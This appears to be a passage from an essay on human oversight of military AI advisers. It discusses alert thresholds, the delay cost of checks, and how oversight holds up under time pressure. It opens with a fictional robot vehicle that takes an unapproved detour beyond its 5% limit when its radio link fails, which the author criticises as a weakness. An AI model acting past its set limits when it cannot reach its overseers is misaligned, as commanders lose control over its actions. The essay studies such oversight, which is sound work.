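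In one fictional example, a robot vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report if its risk of detection rises above a set limit, or if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, so it continues and informs him. Then a detour around a fallen tree would add 7%. The vehicle requests permission, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour while it is under way, and the soldier reaches hospital.

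The equivalent for an adviser would be standing instructions about when to interrupt the commander. He might tell it to propose moves freely but alert him before any building is left with fewer than two teams, or whenever a forecast changes by more than ten percentage points. This suits a busy officer better than approving every suggestion. Hepworth and colleagues think their approach could extend to all military AI, though the vehicle carries out tasks, whereas an adviser only proposes them.

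Their story also exposes a weakness, since the 5% limit stopped holding as soon as the vehicle could not reach the commander. The result was good because the story was written that way. A limit on exposing a clinic must hold when the radio fails, unless the commander has decided beforehand that it need not. Hepworth and colleagues also place part of the accountability on the military unit as a whole. Unless named people answer for the weights, the data and the order, responsibility could again be shared without belonging to anyone.

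An armed force could estimate whether a check is worth its delay, though neither approach can show this in general. In the twelve-team example, moving the teams in time saves an extra 0.4 of a building. If a two-minute check makes the move too late in one case in ten, the delay loses an average of 0.04 of a building. Suppose one plan in 20 contains an error that would lose a further building, and the check catches half of these errors. The check then saves an average of 0.025 of a building, so it is not worth the delay. It would be worth it if one plan in ten contained such an error, because it would then save 0.05. The force could get all of these rates from exercises.

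Amoroso and colleagues note that software in nuclear warning systems may detect a launch sooner, but verifying its warning can use up the time saved. An army should therefore count checking time when it claims that an AI adviser speeds up decisions.

War on the Rocks suggests that software could do some of the checking by continuously testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could catch a recommendation that breaks a rule in seconds. But a second program that used the same site database would also classify the school as empty, so it could not replace the call to the platoon leader.

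### Five minutes and a day

The checks can be applied to two versions of the same problem. In one, a commander has five minutes before attackers reach the buildings, and his teams need two minutes to move. In the other, he expects the attack tomorrow.

| Check | With five minutes | With a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approved weights and fixed rules | Survive if someone approved them earlier | He can ask for changes |
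| Tests on disputed cases | Survive if testers ran them earlier | Staff can try a few local cases |
| Advance control directive | Survives, unless a condition for lapsing applies | He can write or revise one |
| Own estimate | One building, named in 15 seconds | A separate staff plan |
| Site given up and next-best plan | Survives in full | Survives in full |
| Warning of a close choice | Survives as one line on the screen | Staff can vary the weights and forecasts |
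| Referral upward | He informs his superior and follows the default | He can obtain troops or drop a task |
| Reduced delegation | The software shows two plans | He can gather information first |
| Separate records | Automatic log and a short voice message | Written reasons |
| Independent inquiry | Survives | Survives |

The commander with five minutes has three minutes to decide. Naming a building takes 15 seconds and reading the display another 15. He might spend 45 seconds asking the platoon leader who is inside the clinic, 30 warning its staff and ten recording his reason. These steps take just under two minutes, which leaves about one for thinking. He has no time to argue about whether the clinic should count for 0.6 or 1, so if nobody settled that beforehand, he will probably accept whatever number is in the software.

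With a day to decide, there is time for remedies as well as checks. Staff could evacuate the clinic, although a visible evacuation might show the enemy which building will be empty. A superior could send four more teams so that every building keeps its guards. But approvals can go out of date within a day. If the senior commander agrees at noon to leave a school unguarded, and families move in at dusk, the approvals will be based on outdated information about the building. The company commander still has to ask who is inside before he moves the guards.
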